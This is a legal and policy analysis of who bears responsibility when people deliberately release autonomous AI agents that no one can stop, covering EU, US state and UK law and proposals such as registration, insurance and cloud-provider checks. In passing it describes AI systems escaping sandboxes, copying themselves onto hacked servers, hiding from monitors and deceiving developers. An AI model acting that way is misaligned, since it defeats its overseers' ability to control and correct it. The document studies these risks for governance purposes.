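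But the firm can comply more cheaply by ruling out hiring, credit and every other Annex III use throughout its materials. It can then keep selling agents without a stop control for other uses, so the Act gives it more reason to change its materials than to redesign its product. If it instead gave the software away under an open-source licence, most of the Act would not apply unless the system was high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules.

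The authority that would supervise the firm depends on who developed the model. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. National authorities supervise most others, including those a firm builds on somebody else's model. If a national authority suspects a breach involving a system the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to act, but the office has up to four months to reply, which is a long time if the system is an agent that can copy itself.

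### Whether any prohibition applies

Article 5 now bans ten practices, whether or not the system is high-risk. The list does not include starting an agent that no human can stop.

The Article 5 prohibition most relevant to a released agent is the ban on purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. A firm whose agents tricked pensioners into paying for the agents' servers might breach it, and so might the start-up. The hobbyist would probably fall outside the ban as a private user. In each case the breach would lie in the deception, so an honest agent could run indefinitely without violating Article 5.

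The two newest bans, which took effect on December 2, 2026, cover AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Their division of responsibility would also suit rules against deliberate release, although the bans don't concern autonomy.

A provider breaches them by marketing a system for that purpose, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A deployer breaches them only by using a system for that purpose. In recital 12, the European Union adds that providers with effective control over a system could monitor misuse, and that what counts as reasonable corrective action depends partly on how the provider distributes the system, for example as open source.

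An equivalent ban could forbid companies from marketing agents that customers can easily put beyond anyone's control, and forbid deployers from deliberately putting agents beyond anyone's control. It would cover the start-up and the firm, but not the hobbyist unless legislators extended it to private use.

One objection is that an abusive image harms someone as soon as it exists, whereas a released agent may never harm anyone. An outright ban is therefore harder to justify for a weak agent that sells posters than for one that can break into computers. Legislators could limit the ban to agents above some level of capability, but they would then have to measure that capability.

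### Who has the most control

Gardhouse and colleagues find that the only duties the Act places on deployers relevant to whether a high-risk agent performs properly are to monitor it and keep logs. They call this concerning because the deployer has "perhaps the greatest ability to control AI agents in deployment", through its choice of tools, permissions and operating environment.

On misuse, however, they argue that model providers have far greater leverage, because providers decide when to release new capabilities, who can use them and what security measures to include. The Act broadly follows this view by placing its most specific duties against misuse on the providers of systemic-risk models.

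The deployer's control over an AI is less useful for preventing deliberate release than it appears, because anyone who releases an AI deliberately is a deployer who intends to give up that control. Adding to the deployer's duties would do little to stop a founder who has already decided to ignore them.

Heavier duties would still help when the deployer is a company and the person trying to release an agent is one of its employees. If the company had to ensure that two people could stop every agent, a single engineer could not make one impossible to stop without a colleague noticing. Such a rule would also make it less likely that agents are abandoned, since someone would have to take over when an overseer left.

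Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that some American software companies have passed responsibility for managing risks to their users, which can work badly when users lack practical control. But model providers cannot foresee every risk from an agent's particular tools and surroundings. The system provider, which sits between the model provider and the user, writes the software that starts and stops the agent. It is therefore well placed to make the agent shut down unless a named person regularly confirms that they are still in charge.

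Article 14 already requires a similar control, but only for agents with a high-risk purpose. Extending it to any agent that can spend money and run unattended would make the duty depend on what the agent can do. Even then, a hobbyist who writes the software at home could leave the control out.

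## What do other laws say about deliberate release?

American state laws on the most powerful models, rules on compensation for harm, and criminal law could also apply to a deliberate release. The state laws require developers to plan ahead. The compensation rules and criminal law mostly apply once the agent has hurt somebody or broken into a system.

### Does a released agent "evade" anyone's control?

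California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and requires their largest developers to manage "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

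- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The clause on evading control fits a deliberately released agent badly, though it seems to have been written for autonomous agents. To evade control, a model has to get away from someone who is trying to control it. A user who destroys the only password has given up control, so the agent has not evaded that user.

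An agent that a customer deliberately releases might still evade the developer's control. It does so if it runs on a hosted model and hides from the developer's monitors to keep its access, whatever the customer wanted. A developer that published the model's weights no longer has such control. If the weights were stolen, the developer still wants control but has lost it to the thief.

In California's law, the narrow reading of "evading" is stronger, because evading is something the model does. A broader reading would cover any model that has ended up outside control, and the broad reading seemed better for the similar word "losing" in the EU's Code of Practice. But the narrow reading leaves less of a gap in California, because the clause on unsupervised conduct applies whether or not anybody wanted the supervision to end. That clause would cover an agent that its user set free and that later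 attacks a power grid.

The clause on unsupervised conduct still leaves out a lot, because it lists only a few crimes and requires enormous harm. An agent that stole $10,000 a day would need about 274 years to pass $1 billion. A thousand copies could do it in 100 days, but the state would have to persuade a court that the thefts were a single incident.

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, so publishing its weights counts as deployment. A developer covered by the law must therefore consider what others might do with a downloaded model if a catastrophe is foreseeable.

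### What the state laws make developers do

The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. When it deploys a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

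This gives voluntary frameworks some legal force. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million each time a large developer breaks its own framework. But the company writes the framework, so it can avoid a penalty over deliberate release by making no commitment about it. None of the four company frameworks described earlier has a threshold for deliberate release. The maximum penalty is also small, at 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Developers with less revenue must still report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

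Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law did not require OpenAI to report the July break-in at Hugging Face, because developers need to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion in the text covers only models that deceive their developer during a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The lack of injuries therefore better explains why OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

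A released agent that has not yet injured anyone would normally go unreported for the same reason. A theft of model weights would too, although companies that signed the EU's Code must report one within five days.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three definitions of catastrophic risk as virtually identical, so all three share the difficulty with "evading".

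| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
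| Can victims sue under the act? | No | No | No |

Under a clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, nothing in the law prevents a large developer from arguing that another person, entity or factor is responsible for the harm. A developer would probably make this argument first in a case of deliberate release, though the clause doesn't guarantee that it would succeed.

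None of these laws places a duty on the releaser, or on a cloud provider that only rents out the computer. They also do not cover small models. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself onto hacked servers in tests, would reach the 10²⁶ threshold only if its developer had trained it on about 617 trillion tokens. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

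### The stronger duty that California rejected

In 2024 California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047. The state senate had approved it by 32 votes to 1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). The final bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of causing, or materially enabling, a critical harm. It would also have forbidden them to make a model available if that risk remained, a ban that SB 53 does not contain.

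SB 1047 also covered modified copies. A fine-tuned version still counted as a derivative of the original developer's model unless the computation used to modify it reached a threshold, initially set at 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Removing a model's refusals with a weekend of training would have used far less, so the original developer would have had to consider the altered version when deciding whether to publish.

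The bill would have required a developer to be able to shut down its model fully, but only the copies it controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train one of the largest models, and be able to switch off the machines that customer was using. Someone renting a single server at $1–2 an hour to run a released agent would have fallen below that threshold and gone unnoticed.

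Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. KQED quotes his objection that focusing only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". This was a good objection for deliberate release, since a small model may be all a releaser needs. But it applies just as well to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later and which has a similar threshold and a much weaker duty.

### Federal attempts to override the states

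President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override, or pre-empt, one. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

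Members of Congress made several proposals in 2026. A bipartisan House draft in June would have blocked some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), who was one of the draft's two sponsors, said it would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal attempt so far, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

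The same sponsors proposed the FRONTIER Act in July, which would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (summarised in Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill would pre-empt state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

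That omission matters if an insider plans the release. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain dangers to the Attorney General or a federal authority. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, and keeps reports about a director or officer away from that person. If Congress replaced these rules with a law without similar protections, an employee who learned that the chief executive planned to release an agent could be less protected than today.

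A Senate draft reported in September would go further than SB 53. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in federal court, and it would override state AI laws. No text was public at the time, and Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, described the work as being about biological or nuclear threats, so a final bill might not cover deliberate release.

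Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports. This could work well against an agent on a hosted model, but if the agent runs on downloaded weights, someone would have to find the machine before the department could send the order to its owner.

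Negligence claims in the United States rest mostly on state law, so a federal pre-emption clause broad enough to cover them could remove victims' main way of making a careless developer pay damages.

### When a stranger's act breaks the chain

A person who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their loss. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) notes that an AI agent is not a legal person, so any liability must fall on the people or organisations around it. The law firm thinks courts can apply these principles to harm caused by an agent, although the facts are new.

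The releaser is easier to hold liable than the developer. Starting an agent that nobody can stop is hard to defend as reasonable care if the agent could foreseeably injure someone. In a claim against the developer, a stranger's deliberate act comes between the decision to publish and the injury. Courts often treat such an act as breaking the chain of causation, so that only the stranger is liable.

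Foreseeability is the main exception. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a third party's act, even a crime, does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a security company that leaves a warehouse unlocked can't escape liability on the grounds that a burglar committed the theft.

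In two cases, the House of Lords looked closely at whether the defendant had control over the people who caused the damage. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped while their guards slept and damaged a yacht. The court held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty because the offenders were in its custody. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The cinema's owner was not liable because it had no control over the vandals and didn't know that people had been starting fires there.

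Suppose a developer publishes a capable model, and a stranger removes its refusals and releases it as an agent. Months later the agent disrupts a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The developer resembles the cinema's owner more than the Home Office, because it has no control over the stranger. The developer's lawyers might also cite *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which New York's highest court held that gun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained handguns a duty to market and distribute the guns carefully.

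The patient's family would reply that the developer knew more than the cinema's owner did. Researchers have shown that models can replicate themselves, and people openly sell hosting for agents without operators. A developer's own documents could also help the family. OpenAI, for example, warned that attackers could retrain gpt-oss. Depending on what the developer did next, a court might take such a warning as proof that it had thought about the risk responsibly or that it had foreseen the harm.

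A family that proves foreseeability must still show that the developer was careless. A developer that tested whether an altered version of its model could replicate itself, and found it poor at the task, might have taken reasonable care even though the release happened. A developer that ran no such test would find it harder to defend its conduct. The family must also show that care would have made a difference. The developer could again argue from marginal risk, saying that the stranger would have downloaded a rival's model instead. This would be a strong defence if an equally capable open model were available at the time, but a court might answer that this developer's model did the damage and that the hypothetical release of another model does not excuse it.

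A claim against a publisher would probably fail in many courts today, but such claims should become easier to win as evidence accumulates. A claim over a hosted model is already stronger if the developer saw that a customer's agent had no owner and kept serving it. After a theft, a claim would depend on whether the developer's security was reasonable, since that security was meant to prevent theft.

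Employers are often liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. But an engineer who secretly releases an agent against orders may be acting outside that work, so the victim might instead have to prove that the employer supervised the engineer carelessly. HSF Kramer says nobody knows whether courts will extend an employer's automatic liability to wrongs committed by an AI agent.

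Many victims of a released agent would have no negligence claim against anyone but the releaser, and perhaps not even against the releaser. Unless the parties had some special relationship, American and English courts usually refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, such as $500 that the agent cheated someone out of.

All of this happens after the injury, and some campaigners want courts to act sooner. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order instead of damages, and argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had reported lawyers' doubts about whether anyone can sue before a disaster. The complaint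 partly answers those doubts by relying on break-ins that have already happened. Those break-ins were escapes, however, and a court order that stopped escapes would not necessarily affect people who release AI deliberately.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. Models published earlier, such as Kimi K3, stay under the 1985 directive, whose drafters had physical goods in mind.

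Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer makes or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who shares a small model would qualify, but a company that gives away weights to attract paying customers would find it much harder to argue that it does. Moonshot's licence for K3 puts conditions on some commercial users, so the model may not count as free and open-source software. If a business builds a volunteer's free model into a commercial product, the business can be liable for defects in the model, but the volunteer is not.

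The directive favours victims more than negligence law does in one important way: it does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product. If a developer's model was defective, the developer therefore gains little by blaming whoever released it, and the main question is what counts as "defective".

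A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which the recitals extend to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration. Training away a model's refusals and destroying the password are deliberate acts, which makes them very different from that example.

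The victim could argue instead that the model is defective because anyone can remove its refusals in an afternoon. But that is true of practically every open model, so a court might decide that nobody is entitled to expect better. The developer could also argue that the model became defective only when the stranger altered it, which is a defence if the change was outside the developer's control. Anyone who substantially changes a product and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. The victim's case is stronger if the model ignored a harmless instruction, because under the recitals, manufacturers are responsible if they design products that can develop unexpected behaviour.

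Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. So a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim for a break-in, and a pensioner could not claim for money the agent had tricked them into sending.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases where the victim must prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's breach of duty caused the AI's harmful output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. The presumption could even have covered private users who had materially interfered with how a system operated, such as the hobbyist releasers whom the EU AI Act does not regulate.

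The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who want to prove that a releaser or developer was at fault must therefore rely on each country's ordinary rules.

### Is release itself a crime?

A releaser who tells an agent to break into computers or run scams is using it as a tool, and commits a crime in much the same way as someone who does those things by hand. Cases are harder when the agent has harmless instructions, or none, and has not yet done anything wrong.

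The closest precedent is a case about a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released one to show how weak network security was. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers across the United States. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) cite the case in *AI Gone Rogue* because the worm did its damage without further direction from its creator. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991. Prosecutors had to prove that he meant to enter the computers without permission, but not that he meant to damage them.

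The worm was designed to gain unauthorised access, so this was easy to prove. Somebody who puts an agent on a rented server to sell posters doesn't intend unauthorised access. If the agent later breaks into a hospital's computers to get more computing power, a prosecutor can't rely on Morris alone.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a company which disables a model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks might be liable under the recklessness provision of the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But recklessness in that provision concerns the damage, and the defendant must still have accessed a computer intentionally and without permission. According to Cohen and colleagues, no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system rather than a person carries out the intrusion. An executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which people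 use AI to break into computers, but it creates no new offence.

British law has the same difficulty. HSF Kramer explains that section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act covers "causing an act to be done", which might include acts by an agent. But the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised, and recklessness is enough only for its effects. A person who never expected the agent to touch anyone else's computer probably commits no offence under section 3. Someone who knew that the agent was virtually certain to break in would be at greater risk of conviction, since English juries may treat a virtually certain result as intended.

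Computer-misuse law can apply before any damage occurs. In the United States, attempting an intrusion is a crime. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, it is an offence to create a program intending that someone will use it for computer misuse, or to supply one believing that such use is likely. A worm's author can therefore be guilty before the worm enters any machine. The supply offence could in principle cover a developer who publishes model weights, because the Act covers electronic data as well as programs. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer believed the model was likely to be used for hacking, even though it has many lawful uses. Expecting someone to release an agent that obeys the law would not be enough.

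A more general offence comes closer to punishing release itself. Many American states make it a crime to recklessly put other people in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. Someone who released an agent knowing that it was good at attacking hospital systems might be guilty as soon as they released it. Prosecutors would need to prove that the releaser was aware of a substantial risk to life and ignored it. This would be hard if the releaser sincerely believed the AI was gentle, and a weak agent may not pose such a risk.

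So deliberate release is not generally a crime in either country before the agent causes harm. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points to a possible gap in British law and raises the question of whether Parliament should make it a crime to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. Recklessness would be the fairer test for an individual, because a person who releases an agent knowing that it may break into computers deserves punishment more clearly than one who misunderstood a setting.

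### Whom each law reaches, and when

| Law | Developer | Releaser | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on large companies | No | Before harm, through plans and published assessments |
| Negligence | If it was careless and the release was foreseeable | Yes | Almost always after harm |
| EU product liability | If it supplied a defective model commercially | Only if the releaser also counts as a manufacturer | After harm |
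| Computer-misuse law | Only with the required intent or belief | If the releaser intended unauthorised access | Sometimes before harm |
| Reckless endangerment | Unlikely | If the releaser knowingly endangered lives | Before harm, in serious cases |

Finding the releaser may be the biggest obstacle. The operator of MJ Rathbun came forward voluntarily but stayed anonymous. Someone who pays for a server in cryptocurrency and never logs in again leaves less to investigate. HSF Kramer advises victims to preserve evidence of an agent's activity, because identifying its operator may let them recover money they could never get from an anonymous attacker.

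Even if the police find the releaser, the releaser may have no money to compensate victims. The hobbyist with $10,000 has already spent it on the server, and the failed start-up gave its last funds to the agent. Victims will then look for a defendant with money, usually the developer, even where the developer's share of the blame is small. In the worst cases, the developer could not pay either. According to the complaint filed in San Francisco, Anthropic told investors in November that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover.

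Damages and prison sentences don't stop the agent. To stop it, a court would have to order the company that owns the server to switch the server off, and victims would first have to identify that company.

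## How should the duty be divided?

Current law mostly covers who pays after a released agent has hurt somebody. But preventing a release, or ending one quickly, requires specific people to take specific steps. There are four competing principles for deciding who those people should be, and they often lead to different answers for the same release.

### Four principles for placing a duty

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A duty can instead depend on control, so that whoever can stop the system at a given moment must do so. It can depend on profit, because a company that earns money from a risky activity should arguably bear the costs. Or it can depend on intent, as criminal liability usually does, and fall on the person who chose the act.

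| Principle | A: customer of a hosted model | B: downloaded weights | C: insider at the developer | D: stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest prevention | Developer | Developer before publication; cloud provider afterwards | Developer | Developer before the theft; cloud provider afterwards |
| Control at the time | Customer until the release; then the developer and whoever owns the machines | Releaser until the release; then whoever owns the machines | Developer, until a copy leaves its systems | Thief or buyer until the release; then whoever owns the machines |
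| Profit | Developer, and any company whose application the customer uses | Cloud provider, from rent; perhaps the developer, indirectly | Developer, from the model but not from the release | Thief, if they sell the weights; cloud provider, from rent |
| Intent | Customer | Releaser | Insider | Thief or buyer |

Assigning the duty by intent always places it on the person who deliberately releases the AI. That is right for punishment but does little for prevention, because the releaser is the one person determined not to carry out the duty.

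The other principles mostly lead to the same conclusion about routes A and C, where the developer runs the model, earns money from it and can monitor it fairly cheaply. They conflict most over downloaded weights, because the developer controls nothing after publication and may earn nothing from the releaser, yet could have tested an altered version beforehand at modest cost. Profit is a poor guide here because a volunteer who publishes a model for nothing creates the same danger as a company that publishes it to attract customers. If the releaser owns the hardware, perhaps nobody profits.

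Assigning the duty only to whoever can prevent harm most cheaply can also leave worthwhile precautions undone. Suppose, for illustration, that releases cause $10 million of expected harm a year. A developer's test costs $0.5 million and prevents a fifth of that harm, while checks by cloud providers cost $3 million and prevent half. The test prevents more harm per dollar, but a rule that required only the test would leave $8 million of harm. If the two work independently, requiring both would cost $3.5 million and prevent $6 million of harm.

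In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make the control principle more precise. They divide an AI system into layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did, and would make each participant liable for failures in the layers that participant controls. This helps with deliberate release because somebody usually still controls the server, the payment account or the hosted model, even though nobody controls the released agent as a whole.

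The principles are easier to reconcile if each applies to a different question. Whoever can take a precaution at the lowest cost would be responsible for taking it before a release, and whoever has control would be responsible for acting afterwards. Those who profit would pay into a compensation fund, and punishment would depend on intent.

### The problem of many hands

When several parties could each have prevented a harm, each can blame another. Philosophers and lawyers call this the problem of many hands. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval for purchases, the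 user could have withheld their credit card, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

When someone releases an AI using downloaded weights, the parties involved have even more excuses, all of which may be true. The developer can say that it published a model that refused such requests, and whoever removed the refusals can say that they never started an agent. The host can say that it only stored a file, and the cloud provider that it respected its customer's privacy.

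Gardhouse and colleagues think the hardest cases involve companies that supply an agent's tools, because these companies fall outside the main roles in the EU AI Act. Responsibility is spread further when agents communicate with one another. Shapira and colleagues found that agents triggered one another's behaviour, and concluded that under current designs responsibility can be neither clearly attributed nor enforced.

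Even a company that controls nearly everything can respond to blame by pointing to others. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, asking a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major lab had identified. Other labs' difficulties do not change what OpenAI could have done on its own servers, though the complaint may be fair as an objection to who gets sued.

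Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. They also want society to agree on basic precautions for each party, so that after an accident people can ask who failed to take theirs. The agreed precautions seem more useful against deliberate release, because a host that ignored a warning about a model could not defend itself by criticising the developer's tests. But a release might still happen even if every party took its precautions, so victims would need some other source of compensation.

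### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict liability for frontier developers, but only for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. The liability would also be "limited", meaning capped, and "exclusive", meaning that victims could claim only against the developer.

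International treaties on nuclear power work in much this way and require plant operators to carry insurance. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses nuclear energy as a model for AI, alongside health care and cybersecurity. An insurer that might have to pay for a release would have reason to inspect the developer's security, and could charge more if the developer had never tested whether its models could replicate themselves. Victims would also avoid the problem of many hands, because the law would already specify whom to sue.

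But a rule written for catastrophic accidents would need adapting. Legislators would have to decide whether a stranger's deliberate act counts as an accident, and a pensioner whom an agent cheated out of $500 would get nothing. Exclusive liability would also remove the cloud provider's financial reason to switch off a machine that only it could switch off, so regulators would need a separate power to fine the provider.

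Published weights are the hardest to insure. An insurer can visit a developer's data centre but can't track every copy of a published model, so the policy would cover unknown users and uses with no end date. *Catastrophic Liability* borrows from cybersecurity the idea that developers have a duty to patch their products, but people who download a model don't have to install the patch. Strict liability therefore suits route C best, where the developer is insuring its own staff and servers, and route B worst.

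Deployers could carry insurance too. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for deployers would discourage people from using agents at all unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Their warning supports the registration system they are promoting, but insurers do need to know which agents they are covering.

Under a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, the highest tier of registration would require a surety bond, which is a financial guarantee provided in advance. This would help with the failed start-up described earlier, because the guarantee would exist before the founder ran out of money, but a hobbyist acting in secret would not buy a bond.

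### Duties that grow with an agent's autonomy

Deployers of agents that do more on their own could have to take more precautions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) provides a possible scale, based on what remains for the user to do:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and asks for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over |
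| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks |
| 4 | Approver | Approves important actions and removes obstacles |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only use an emergency off-switch |

An outside body would test the agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. One method is to run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually add human help until it succeeds often enough.

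Even a level 5 agent has an off-switch, so a released agent falls outside the scale. A law based on the scale could require a named overseer at level 4 and two people able to use the off-switch at level 5, and forbid any agent beyond level 5. This would fill a gap in the EU AI Act, under which greater autonomy does not by itself increase a deployer's duties.

The certificates have weaknesses as a basis for law. They are for agent developers, but a deployer can invalidate one by later adding a tool or changing the setting. Autonomy is also only part of the danger. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that runs continuously without supervision but can use only a calculator. The duties should therefore depend both on what an agent can reach, such as money and servers, and on how little a human is involved.

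### Identifiers and registration

Most proposals for identifying agents try to connect each agent to a person who must answer for it. The most developed proposal, in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), would create the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold property and make contracts, but the law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. A business could check the certificate in a public registry in a fraction of a second and see, for example, that the agent may spend up to $10,000. The business would not normally learn the owner's name, but investigators could.

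Arbel and colleagues expect some companies to register voluntarily, but they want the law to require registration for agents that take significant actions in public. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, for example, cannot check its registration beforehand. Some agents will lie about who they are, some customers prefer anonymity, and some businesses would rather not know. The law would therefore also require businesses to check an agent's registration, and those that did not could share liability for harm the agent caused.

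Registration would hinder a releaser whose agent has to buy things. A registered owner who destroyed the password would still be the owner. An unregistered agent would struggle to find a law-abiding company to rent it a server. The benefit depends on how many businesses take part. Blycha and colleagues argue for registering agents as soon as they are created, because every unregistered agent already in use makes the system less effective.

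The A-corp could also make release easier. Its owner must be identifiable but does not have to be able to stop the AIs that run it, so an agent could have a legal owner, its own money, and no human in control. Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, although Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold them liable for more in cases of fraud or inadequate funding, and would give no such protection to anyone who intentionally created a harmful AI. A simple improvement would be to cancel the registration unless the owner regularly proves that the off-switch works.

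Shavit and colleagues prefer to keep identification optional in many settings, because a record of everyone's agents could be used for surveillance. They would let banks and others demand it when the stakes are high. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a more ambitious scheme called ETHOS, with a global registry and compulsory insurance. None of these proposals has a track record, and the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to know whether such systems would work at scale.

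### Checks by cloud providers and hosting sites

A law could require companies that rent out computers to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. An identity check would at least give investigators a name, but it would help more to ask the customer every month to confirm that a named person can still stop the machine. If nobody answered, the provider could suspend the machine after a warning. Confirming would take honest customers a few minutes a year, and a hospital could name several people so that one missed email didn't lead to a suspension.

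Unlike the check in California's rejected SB 1047, this one would have to cover small customers, because someone releasing an autonomous AI may need only a single server.

Shavit and colleagues suggest that the data centre's operator could stop an agent when its user can't or won't. If the operator could have halted significant ongoing harm and did not, it might be partly responsible. They also suggest automatic shutdowns, similar to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange, when warning signs such as a rush of new jobs from unknown accounts pass a set level. The operator would need to know roughly which agents it was running, which would meaningfully reduce privacy.

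These checks don't cover people who own their hardware, and they may soon miss some agents that don't have any hardware of their own. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe tests at Anthropic in which a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They think small models may be only months from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. The copies would spread slowly, doubling in number over days, but nobody could shut them all off from a central point. Makers of such devices may therefore need duties too, starting with ordinary security updates.

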